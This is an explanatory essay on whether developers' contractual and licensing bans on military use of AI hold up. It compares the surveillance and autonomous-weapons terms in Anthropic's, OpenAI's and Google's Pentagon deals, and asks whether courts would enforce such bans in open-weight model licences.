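# How well contractual and licensing bans on military use of AI hold up

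## What a ban on military use is and where it is written

A ban on military use is a developer's rule forbidding some or all military uses of its artificial intelligence (AI) system. It is a type of use restriction, which is a clause or pledge that forbids certain uses of a product but allows others. Companies write these bans because the most capable AI systems are general-purpose. A language model that summarises insurance claims can also summarise intercepted phone calls.

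Countries have their own laws on weapons and surveillance, which apply regardless of a company's terms. A developer's ban is a private addition to those laws and covers only that developer's product. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes the US arrangement as "regulation by contract", in which the rules for military AI come increasingly from agreements between the government and individual vendors, and less from statutes. The government party is usually the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

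### Five places to write a ban

Bans on military use appear most plainly in public licences. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are what someone needs to run it. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own computers under the licence that comes with the files. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2023) wrote a licence, later used for its V3 model, whose list of forbidden uses includes "For military use in any way". The licence binds every person or organisation that uses the permissions it grants, and anyone who passes the model on must include the same restrictions in their agreement with the next user. As licensor, DeepSeek could sue for breach under Chinese law in the courts of Hangzhou.

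Researchers call a term of this type a behavioural-use clause. The best-known licences with such clauses are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL licences. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that 41,700 model repositories on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, were under RAIL licences in January 2024, or 24 per cent of all repositories there with a licence. Two older software licences without use restrictions, Apache and MIT, covered more than half. McDuff and colleagues also compared seven licences and found terms on discrimination, disinformation and lawbreaking in almost all of them, but military terms in only some. A developer can also drop the ban for its next model. For example, an automated summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, describes a DeepSeek licence captured in 2026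 as having no use limits.

Many developers keep their weights private and instead sell access over a network to models running on their own servers or a cloud company's. They usually put the ban in a usage policy, a list of permitted and forbidden uses that is part of the contract with customers. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), an early version from the American company behind the Claude models, applied to anyone who used its tools. The vendor would be the one to enforce the ban, and it can act without going to court. Under that policy, Anthropic could send a warning or change the customer's safety settings. A vendor can also write different rules for different buyers. Anthropic's later *Usage Policy* allows contracts that adjust the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authorities.

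Governments often want their own terms, in which case the ban is written into a negotiated contract. *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026) points out that restrictions in such a contract come from bargaining, not from a regulatory default. OpenAI published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes, with stated limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it were breached. Because the contract binds only OpenAI and the Pentagon, a person whom the military monitored in violation of its terms would have no rights under it and would have to rely on the Constitution and the surveillance statutes.

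A ban can also be a condition of selling a company. When Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, the acquisition agreement barred military and intelligence use of any technology "coming out of DeepMind", according to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Turner, a research scientist who resigned from the company in June 2026, quotes him in the essay *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Such a condition binds the buyer, and the sellers are the ones who have a claim under it. DeepMind's sellers went to work for Google, so a complaint would have set Google's own executives against the company. An army that later rents Google's computers has not agreed to any such condition.

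The last place a ban can be written is a published corporate principle. In 2018 Google announced that it would not design or deploy AI for weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both commitments in February 2025. Such a principle is a statement about the company's own conduct. It puts no duty on customers and gives outsiders no contract to sue on. Staff, journalists and the public can complain, but the effect depends on how much the company cares. Principles also tend to cover less than people assume. TIME noted in 2024 that Google's did not rule out selling AI to military clients.

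### Three ways a military gets a model

A military can download an open-weight model. In November 2024, Pomfret and Pang reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that researchers at institutions linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early version of Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta. The researchers trained it further on military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company called the use unauthorised. But Meta had few means of enforcing its terms, because a user who has the files needs nothing more from the developer.

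The second route is to buy directly from the developer. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A developer that sells directly knows who its customer is and can bargain over terms before delivery. If it also runs the model on its own servers, it keeps some control afterwards.

Often, though, the military gets a model through an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into a system it sells to the military. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, is the main example in the cases that follow. According to Tillipman, Claude reached classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Such an arrangement involves at least two contracts, one between the developer and the integrator and another between the integrator and the government, and the developer has signed only the first. Cloud companies are a similar channel.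 TIME reported that Google had bundled DeepMind's technology into its cloud software and sold it to governments and militaries, including Israel's Ministry of Defense. Google answered that its Israeli contract was for ministries that accept its terms of service, and that the work was not directed at military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence.

A military can get an AI model by several routes at once. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes how the Pentagon got Claude. It had used a government version through partner companies' platforms since March 2025, four months before its direct agreement with Anthropic. Other defence contractors supplied products that contained Claude or that they had made with its help. A ban covers all of these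 routes only if it appears in every contract along them.

### Total bans and narrow bans

DeepSeek's 2023 clause is a total ban that excludes military users whatever the task, so it covers payroll and translation as well as targeting. DeepMind's sale condition was also total. When the ChatBIT story appeared, Meta's Llama terms were total too, prohibiting use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

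A narrow ban allows military customers but forbids particular uses, commonly lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Mass surveillance broadly means using AI to watch or profile a population at large, beyond people whom investigators have already identified. American companies usually limit the surveillance ban to surveillance at home. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon protected Americans, and OpenAI refers to "domestic" surveillance. Neither company's ban covers mass surveillance of people in other countries.

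Narrow bans still permit much military work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the usage policy that Anthropic applied to the Pentagon's platform partners in January 2026 allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the American campaign against Iran. Anthropic's ban on weapons that fire without a human decision could allow this use, since it does not forbid software that suggests targets to a human.

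Most of the bans that survive are narrow, largely because of bargaining with the Pentagon. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a system for anything the law allows, even if the vendor's policy forbids it. In negotiations, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to give up two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Google's April 2026 contract has weaker language on the same two subjects. As quoted in Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), the parties agree that the system "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight, and Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions.

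### What it takes for a ban to hold up

A ban holds up if it prevents the use it prohibits. Six conditions must hold for it to stop a user who would rather ignore it.

1. The wording covers the use. OpenAI's contract forbids "intentional" domestic surveillance, and Tillipman warns that information about Americans produced as a by-product of some other task might fall outside that word.
2. The clause binds the user. A principle on a company's website does not bind a customer. A licence binds someone who downloads a model only if a court would enforce it against them.
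3. The restriction reaches the final user. An analyst who works with an integrator's product may never have seen the developer's terms, and the integrator's contract with the government may differ from them.
4. The vendor can see a breach. Anthropic had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude, the court found, and no technical means of enforcing its policy there. OpenAI, which supplies the Pentagon only through the cloud, says it can check compliance with classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests.
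5. The vendor can act in time. A contract dispute may take months or years to resolve, and terminating the contract does not undo a strike or a search that has already happened.
6. The vendor keeps the rule. Google's weapons principle lasted from 2018 to 2025.

A ban works only if all six of these conditions hold, so it can fail even when most of them do. For illustration, if each condition held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together only about 53 per cent of the time (0.9^6). In practice the conditions are not independent, since a vendor that runs the model on its own servers is better placed both to see a breach and to stop it.

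A contractor that reads and follows the terms does not have to be watched, and even a clause that no court has tested can keep a cautious company away from a project. Voluntary compliance may be a large part of what bans achieve, but it is hard to measure because a use that nobody attempted leaves few traces. The Pentagon fought to have Anthropic's restrictions deleted even though it knew, or could have known, that Anthropic could not enforce them technically. This is indirect evidence that the restrictions had some effect.

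### The product and the activity

Even a ban that meets every condition only keeps one vendor's product out of a military activity. The activity may still go ahead without that product, and people often confuse the two outcomes in public arguments about these bans. Keeping the product out is enough for a developer or engineer who does not want to contribute to autonomous weapons, but someone who wants fewer such weapons also needs the activity to stop, or at least to become slower or more expensive.

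How much a ban limits the military depends on whether it can use other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". Fortune (2026) reported that by May, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar contracts and only Anthropic had refused. A court later struck down the government's penalties against Anthropic but affirmed that the Pentagon is free to pick another supplier.

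China's military could have used domestic models even if Meta had managed to keep Llama out of its hands. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle powered by DeepSeek, according to TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a Chinese military procurement request for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. Since DeepSeek's licences differ between versions, neither case by itself proves that someone broke the 2023 ban.

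Replacing a supplier still takes time. Tillipman cites reporting that American commanders depended on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. A vendor's refusal can therefore delay or degrade a military activity without ending it. The effect depends on how far the vendor's model is ahead of the best alternative available to the military, and on how deeply the military has built the model into its systems.

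## What the clauses forbid and what they allow

Google and OpenAI both claim the same two red lines for military work, no autonomous weapons and no mass surveillance, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon over the same two issues. But the three companies' terms permit different things because their clauses on these issues use different verbs and conditions.

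Outsiders have seen only parts of these contracts. OpenAI chose which clauses to publish, and The Information, a technology news site, reported Google's wording. The Intercept had to sue for the records behind Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Any reading of the published sentences is provisional, because a definition or remedies clause elsewhere in a contract can weaken a sentence that looks firm by itself.

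| Terms | Operative words | Who first decides what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| RAIL-type licences that have military clauses | No "active deployment of weaponry"; no "military surveillance" | The user, then a court if the developer sues |
| Meta's Llama policy | No "military, warfare" or "espionage" uses | The user, then a court if Meta sues |
| Microsoft's general rule | No "mass surveillance of civilians" | Microsoft |
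| Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon | No "mass surveillance of Americans"; no "lethal autonomous warfare" | Anthropic, if it learns of the use |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract, as amended in March 2026 | "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance"; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy "requires human control" | The Pentagon |
| Google's classified contract, April 2026 | "should not be used for" either purpose "without appropriate human oversight and control" | The Pentagon |

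### Public licences and general terms

McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types. The military ones forbid using a model to deploy weapons, to build or improve military weapons, to work on nuclear weapons, or to carry out military surveillance. These are narrower than DeepSeek's ban on military use "in any way", because they would allow an army to plan its fuel deliveries with the model. The surveillance clause also covers research, so a university laboratory that develops aerial tracking for an air force would be in breach even before the air force used it.

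If a licence has no military clause, only its general terms restrict an armed force. The main restriction, which almost all such licences include, is a ban on breaking the law. This is close to the standard the Pentagon proposes when it asks vendors to allow "any lawful use".

Meta's Llama policy listed military use and warfare as examples of activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm. A defence ministry could argue that using Llama for payroll presents no such risk and is therefore allowed. Meta evidently read the policy more broadly, since it called ChatBIT, an intelligence tool, unauthorised. In November 2024 it opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors, so whether a military use breaks the rule now depends on which country's military is involved.

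Microsoft's rule covers only surveillance. The company's president, Brad Smith, wrote in September 2025 that it does not provide technology to facilitate "mass surveillance of civilians". Unlike the vendors' Pentagon terms, the rule protects people in any country. Its weak points are the words "mass" and "civilians". An intelligence service that stores a whole region's phone calls could say it is looking for militants, and Microsoft would have to decide whether the purpose or the scale matters more.

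### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and much else. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, also listed modelling and simulation among Claude's existing military uses. The two remaining prohibitions do not refer to the law, so a legal use can still breach them.

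This matters most for surveillance. American agencies may buy personal data from brokers without a warrant. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune that letting AI analyse such data in bulk could amount to mass surveillance, and that no law prohibits it. For instance, an agency could buy location records from phone apps and have a model match them with purchases and travel bookings, giving it a detailed record of where millions of people go and whom they meet without tapping a phone. A ban on *unlawful* surveillance would not forbid this, but a ban on mass surveillance of Americans would, at least as Anthropic interprets it.

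Anthropic's terms also have definitional problems. Fortune noted during the dispute that the two sides may have meant different things by "autonomous" and "surveillance". It is unclear how many people a search must cover to count as "mass" surveillance. Autonomous weapons are even harder to define, since a system that shoots down incoming missiles has to fire faster than a person can decide. The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, and Amodei argued over where to draw such lines in emails from the court record, which Dellinger published in *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (2026). The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) reports that Michael wrote there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons.

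The parties also disagreed about how exceptions would work. Michael later declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He described this as an "approval role" in operational decisions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. Still, if a vendor decides when to grant exceptions to its own rule, a commander may well see that as a veto.

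### OpenAI's amended terms

OpenAI's contract allows use for all lawful purposes, then adds limits. The weapons clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so a use breaches the clause only if one of those rules requires human control in that case. The contract cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, which asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each shot. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, an essay by a former CIA lawyer, concludes that the clause achieves effectively nothing because so little law restricts autonomous weapons. OpenAI relies more on keeping the model in the cloud, where it argues the model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon.

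The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directives. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so relaxing them later would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this, because it dates the directive (January 2023) but not "Department policy" in the operative sentence. An unpublished clause may tie the limits to the current laws and policies. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* quotes OpenAI's national security lead on what the company "intended" the phrase to mean, which is weaker evidence than a clause.

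The surveillance terms changed within days. The first version forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which implied that constrained monitoring was acceptable. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced two additional sentences on 2 March. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the parties had agreed to the language but not yet formally signed it. The first new sentence is in the table. In the second, the Pentagon "understands" the limit to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with commercially acquired personal data.

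The first sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", and the effect of those words is uncertain. They might require the Pentagon to obey the law and also to refrain from domestic surveillance. Or they might limit the ban to domestic surveillance that is already illegal, in which case the sentence adds nothing to existing law. Tillipman leans towards the second reading, because the rest of the published contract also sets its limits by reference to laws that the Pentagon interprets. The mention of commercial data supports the first reading. Buying such data is lawful, so a promise not to use it to track Americans makes sense only if the ban goes beyond the law.

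The word "intentionally" narrows the ban further. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) forbids agencies to "intentionally target" Americans, but agencies have still collected large numbers of Americans' messages to foreign targets, treating them as incidental to the search for foreigners. They have later searched those messages for particular Americans. If the Pentagon read OpenAI's contract the same way, it could use a model to search a foreign-intelligence database containing many Americans' messages without any "intentional" domestic surveillance.

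The published text does not define "domestic surveillance" either. FISA's definition of surveillance does not cover analysis of purchased data. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, points out that "tracking" and "monitoring" might imply watching someone over a period. A single query for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a flight might count as neither. The former CIA lawyer adds that "U.S. persons and nationals" covers citizens and permanent residents but not undocumented immigrants or people on temporary visas. OpenAI also says the Pentagon assured it that intelligence agencies such as the NSA will not use the system without a new agreement. It is unclear whether this includes the intelligence branches of the armed services. The lawyer says Army Intelligence, for example, could run such a system with less judicial review.

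Even so, the amendment has some force. If an official used OpenAI's model to follow a named American through purchased location data, the Pentagon would struggle to reconcile that with its own stated understanding. Tech Policy Press raised the harder question of what mass surveillance OpenAI believes the law already permits. OpenAI reports that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. But the Pentagon fought hard to remove Anthropic's ban, which would have added no restriction if such surveillance were always illegal.

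### Google's classified contract

Google's contract covers more uses than OpenAI's published text, but its wording is less binding. According to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, the contract names domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons as uses that the system is "not intended for, and should not be used for". It then adds a qualification, "without appropriate human oversight and control". The clause counts target selection, which does not appear in OpenAI's published text, as part of autonomous weapons. It also does not depend on another rule requiring human control.

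In a contract, "shall not" normally creates a duty, while "should not" reads as advice and "not intended for" describes what the maker had in mind. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told The Information that such wording in Google's deal with the Pentagon carries no legal weight, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. In Bullock's view, it signals that such uses are unwelcome, but the Pentagon could go ahead without breaching the contract.

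"Appropriate human oversight" is just as vague. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes in the same article that it need not require a person to intervene between the choice of a target and the order to fire. Someone who supervises a hundred drones from a control room and can abort the mission might be enough. The phrase "without appropriate human oversight and control" could also apply to the weapons alone or to both the weapons and the surveillance. If it applies to both, the clause allows mass surveillance of Americans as long as somebody supervises it.

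Another sentence denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". So if the two sides disagreed about appropriate oversight of a lawful operation, the Pentagon's view would prevail. The Jerusalem Post reports that Google must also help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Bullock contrasted Google's deal with OpenAI's, which seemed to contain a contractual guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

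### Who should decide what the words mean

Anthropic wanted prohibitions that it would interpret itself. OpenAI and Google accepted limits that the Pentagon interprets, either because the law sets the limit or because the vendor gave up any veto.

The Pentagon's case rests on accountability. Voters choose a president, who appoints the people who run the armed forces, and Congress and the courts can check them, but nobody elects a software company's board. President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", and Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding the fate of the armed forces. Even someone who agrees with Anthropic's two limits could accept this argument. If one supplier may forbid surveillance, another may forbid arms shipments to an ally it disapproves of, and a military with twenty suppliers would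 have twenty sets of rules. A commander also needs to know before an operation whether a tool will be available, and cannot wait for a vendor to interpret its own policy.

Amodei accepted much of this. Anthropic said publicly that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. Its case for limits was partly technical. In January 2026 Amodei told Michael that the proposed guardrails came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. On that view, a ban on autonomous killing resembles a manufacturer's warning that a part will not bear a certain load. The ban on surveillance is harder to defend on technical grounds, because the objection is largely that the model would work well. Amodei defended that ban by telling CBS News that the law had not "caught up", and that for now "we are the ones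 who see this technology on the front line", as Pirate Wires quotes him.

The argument for deferring to elected government is strongest where a legislature has settled the question. Congress has not decided whether the military may use AI on purchased data about Americans, so under an "any lawful use" clause the Pentagon's own lawyers decide whether it may. According to the former CIA lawyer, a use that is only arguably illegal does not breach a promise to act lawfully, and very little in national security is clearly illegal because courts have ruled on few cases. The lawyer's example is a fleet of armed drones stationed around the world with orders to attack foreign leaders whenever the software determines that doing so is in America's interest. The lawyer thinks this should be illegal but that the Pentagon could respectably argue that it is not.

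The government's collection of phone records supports both sides. A statute let the FBI demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and a secret court accepted that this could mean the call records of nearly everyone in the United States. The public learned of it only through a leak in 2013. Elected government did correct the abuse when Congress ended the bulk collection two years later, but by then the executive's interpretation had gone unchallenged in public for years.

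The democratic argument also proves less than Hegseth thought. A vendor that attaches conditions to a sale does not govern the military, because the Pentagon can refuse the conditions and buy elsewhere. The vendor gains something like a veto only once the military depends on its product and cannot replace it quickly. This dependence is a reason for the Pentagon to keep several suppliers, and perhaps to reject unacceptable conditions before it builds a system around a product.

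The former CIA lawyer proposes procedural limits. The company would review novel uses and could withdraw its product from bad ones, and people would have to take a meaningful part in decisions to use force. This would avoid disputes over what "surveillance" means. But a right to review new uses closely resembles the approval role that Michael found unacceptable, so the proposal would probably meet the same resistance.

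### One strike under each clause

Suppose a model processes drone footage, intercepted calls and maps, and outputs a list of proposed targets. An officer approves one and an aircraft bombs it.

DeepSeek's 2023 licence forbids outright the use of its models to list targets for air strikes from footage and intercepted calls. Meta's policy does too, except for militaries that Meta has exempted. Under a RAIL-type licence with military clauses, the surveillance clause probably covers the analysis of the footage. The weapons clause is less certain to apply, because the user could argue that the aircraft deployed the weapon and the model only wrote a list, though a court might reject that argument. Microsoft's rule would apply only if the intercepted calls came from mass surveillance of civilians.

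The three Pentagon vendors' terms all appear to permit the strike. Anthropic forbids lethal *autonomous* warfare, but a person made the decision here. OpenAI's contract restricts using the model to direct weapons independently or to take high-stakes steps without human approval, and the strike involved neither. Google's clause comes closest to covering the strike because it names target selection, but the officer's approval is at least arguably "appropriate human oversight", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

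In the 2026 Iran war, Claude was reportedly proposing targets inside Palantir's Maven system. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds or less. Many officers work in parallel, so this figure does not measure how long anyone spent on a given target. The pace still shows why the quality of the approval matters, but no published clause sets a minimum review time or requires the officer to see the evidence behind a proposal.

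One strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, according to Newsweek, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

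Amodei said in June 2026 that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike, but that a human makes the final decision and such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's limits, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). He was right about the wording, because the policy barred killing without a human decision but set no standard for how well informed that decision had to be. OpenAI's contract does refer to reliability, through the directive's demand for rigorous testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, but the Pentagon would decide whether software that only suggests targets counts as such a system. Even if investigators established that Claude had put the school on the list, Anthropic could not claim a breach of its weapons ban.

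## Whether a court would enforce a licence on a downloadable model

DeepSeek's 2023 licence forbids an army to make target lists with its models, but an army that already has the files can ignore the ban unless a court would enforce it. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, conclude that most such restrictions would be hard to enforce under American law. They then knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, although people had used Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The newer AI rulings described below do not concern military-use clauses either, so any answer is a prediction from older cases about ordinary software.

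A public licence usually gets its force from copyright. Nobody may copy a protected work without the owner's permission, and the licence grants that permission on certain terms. Someone who copies outside those terms is infringing, even if they never agreed to them. This works only if copyright protects what the developer is licensing.

### Whether copyright protects weights

A model's weights start as random numbers, which an algorithm adjusts until the model predicts its training data well. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody chooses them individually. Copyright may therefore not protect them, because American law requires a human author. Under the US Copyright Office's 2023 guidance on AI-generated works, the test is whether a person had "creative control" over the result. The guidance compares someone who writes a prompt to a customer instructing a commissioned artist. Henderson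 and Lemley think the comparison also fits the engineers who train a model, since they choose the data and the method but the algorithm sets the weights. They add that copyright does not cover a "process, system, method of operation", and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The applicant in that case attributed a picture to a machine alone, so the ruling does not settle what happens when engineers have made many of the decisions. The Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge* also describes an AI-generated image called "A Single Piece of American Cheese", which the Copyright Office first refused to register, then accepted once the applicant showed how much control had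 gone into placing each piece of the composite. A developer could try a similar argument about selecting data and adjusting the training until the model behaves as intended, although no engineer can show how each weight was set in the way that the applicant could show where each piece went.

Developers can also argue that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, even though people cannot read it, and that downloading weights copies them just as literally. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a mechanical translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original.

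A developer might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data and argue that the weights are a version of that collection. If it scraped most of the public web and filtered the results automatically, it would struggle to show much creative selection. The argument would also help authors who are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain their works. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) lists two rulings with different outcomes. A Munich court found that OpenAI's model had memorised song lyrics and contained them. The High Court in London declined to treat Stability AI's model as an infringing copy without proof that it stored any of the works. Open-weight developers have the most to lose from the Munich view. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that a company distributing weights would presumably make new copies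 of the memorised works each time it copied the model, which could increase the damages it owes.

The developer probably owns the software that runs the weights, but this helps little because users can run them with other software. Chae, Kim and colleagues find no settled precedent on whether the weights themselves are protected, and they consider protection unlikely (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026).

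DeepSeek's licence falls under Chinese law, and a Chinese court has protected a model under unfair competition law. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained a model that turns selfies into cartoon characters, and a rival's app later offered a very similar effect. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court found the two models nearly identical in architecture and in the data of some of their layers. According to the National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025), the court ruled for Douyin in March 2025 under that law and not copyright law, relying on Douyin's investment and the market advantage the model had brought. An army that sorts drone footage with DeepSeek's weights takes no customers from DeepSeek, so the ruling is a weaker precedent against military users than against rival companies.

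### A condition or a promise

Even if a court accepted that copyright protects weights, the developer would have to show that breaking the military clause counts as infringement. American courts distinguish between conditions and promises (covenants) in a licence. A condition limits the permission to copy, so a user who breaks it is copying without permission. Breaking a promise leaves that permission in place, and the copyright owner can sue only for breach of contract.

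The leading case on licence conditions is *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, which the Federal Circuit decided in 2008. Jacobsen had written software for controlling model trains and given it away under a public licence. *Breach of Conditions in Free and Open Source Software Licenses* (Berquist, 2008) recounts that Katzer copied some of the files without describing the changes or including the licence information, as the licence required. The trial court treated this as at most a breach of contract. The appeals court disagreed, because the licence allowed copying "provided that" users met its terms, and under California law those words create a condition. Jacobsen could therefore sue for copyright infringement.

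Two years later the Ninth Circuit's *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc.* (2010) limited what an owner can achieve with conditions. MDY sold Glider, a bot that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically, and Blizzard's terms of use banned bots. The court held that the ban was only a contractual promise. Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions versus Contract Covenants* (2011) sets out the test: a breach can be infringement only if the user exceeds the licence's scope in a way that involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. Players who ran Glider did not alter or copy the game's software. A computer makes a temporary copy of any program it runs, but the court did not think that was enough. It reasoned that otherwise a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into copyright infringement.

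A ban on military use looks much like Blizzard's ban on bots. An army that runs a model on drone footage does no more copying than a hospital that runs the same model on X-rays. Putting "provided that" in front of the ban would make it read like a condition, but MDY also requires the breach to involve one of the copyright holder's exclusive rights, and this breach would not.

The duty in a RAIL licence to pass on the restrictions is much closer to the conditions in Jacobsen, because distribution is one of the copyright holder's exclusive rights. The developer might also have a case against an army that fine-tunes the model, as ChatBIT's makers did with Llama, if the licence permits adaptation only for non-military purposes. Copyright would therefore be more useful for making distributors pass on the terms, and perhaps for stopping military versions of a model, than for stopping an army from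 running the original.

### The licence as a contract

If copyright fails, the developer has to rely on contract, which requires the user's agreement. The official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion make people click to accept the terms before downloading, which is normally enough to form a contract. If the terms are only behind a link, American courts ask whether the user had reasonable notice of them, and are often sceptical. Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found a usage policy for only about a fifth.

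A developer's licence sometimes undercuts its usage policy. The Chinese company Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under Apache 2.0, which gives everyone broad rights to use the software. Qwen's model pages do not mention the policy, and Chae and colleagues argue that Apache's terms leave no room for added use restrictions. Someone who downloads Qwen and reads its licence has good reason to think that military use is allowed.

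In the United States, even a valid contract can be unenforceable if federal copyright law preempts it, meaning that it overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. Courts disagree on how far this goes. The Seventh Circuit enforced a take-it-or-leave-it software licence in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), reasoning that a contract affects only its parties while copyright affects everyone. The Second Circuit applied preemption more broadly in 2022, when it rejected a claim that Google had broken the lyrics site Genius's terms by copying its transcriptions. In 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, rejected an attempt by X (formerly Twitter) to use its terms to stop another company from scraping public posts and selling the data. Alsup thought X, which did not own the posts, was trying to set up "its own private copyright system".

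A developer that licenses uncopyrightable weights to the whole world could face the same objection. Still, a military clause should fare better than most terms, because it restricts how people use a model rather than whether they copy it. That weakens a copyright claim under MDY but makes a contract claim more likely to survive preemption. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to fail first, and give responsible-use terms a better chance.

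### People who never agreed

A contract binds only the people who made it, which is a serious weakness for open-weight models because their licences generally allow anyone to share the files. People regularly upload copies with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy has made no promise to the developer. DeepSeek's licence requires anyone who shares the model to pass on its restrictions, but this creates only a chain of separate contracts. If one person leaves the restrictions out, nobody further along the chain has agreed to them.

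Outputs are even harder to control. A contractor could run the model on its own computers and sell an army only the results, such as a map of suspected weapons depots. The army would have neither the weights nor a contract with the developer. The developer would also struggle to claim ownership of the map, since many AI companies give up any rights in outputs and courts would probably not recognise such rights anyway. If the licence forbade running the model for military customers, the developer could sue the contractor, but a lawsuit would not oblige the army to stop using the map.

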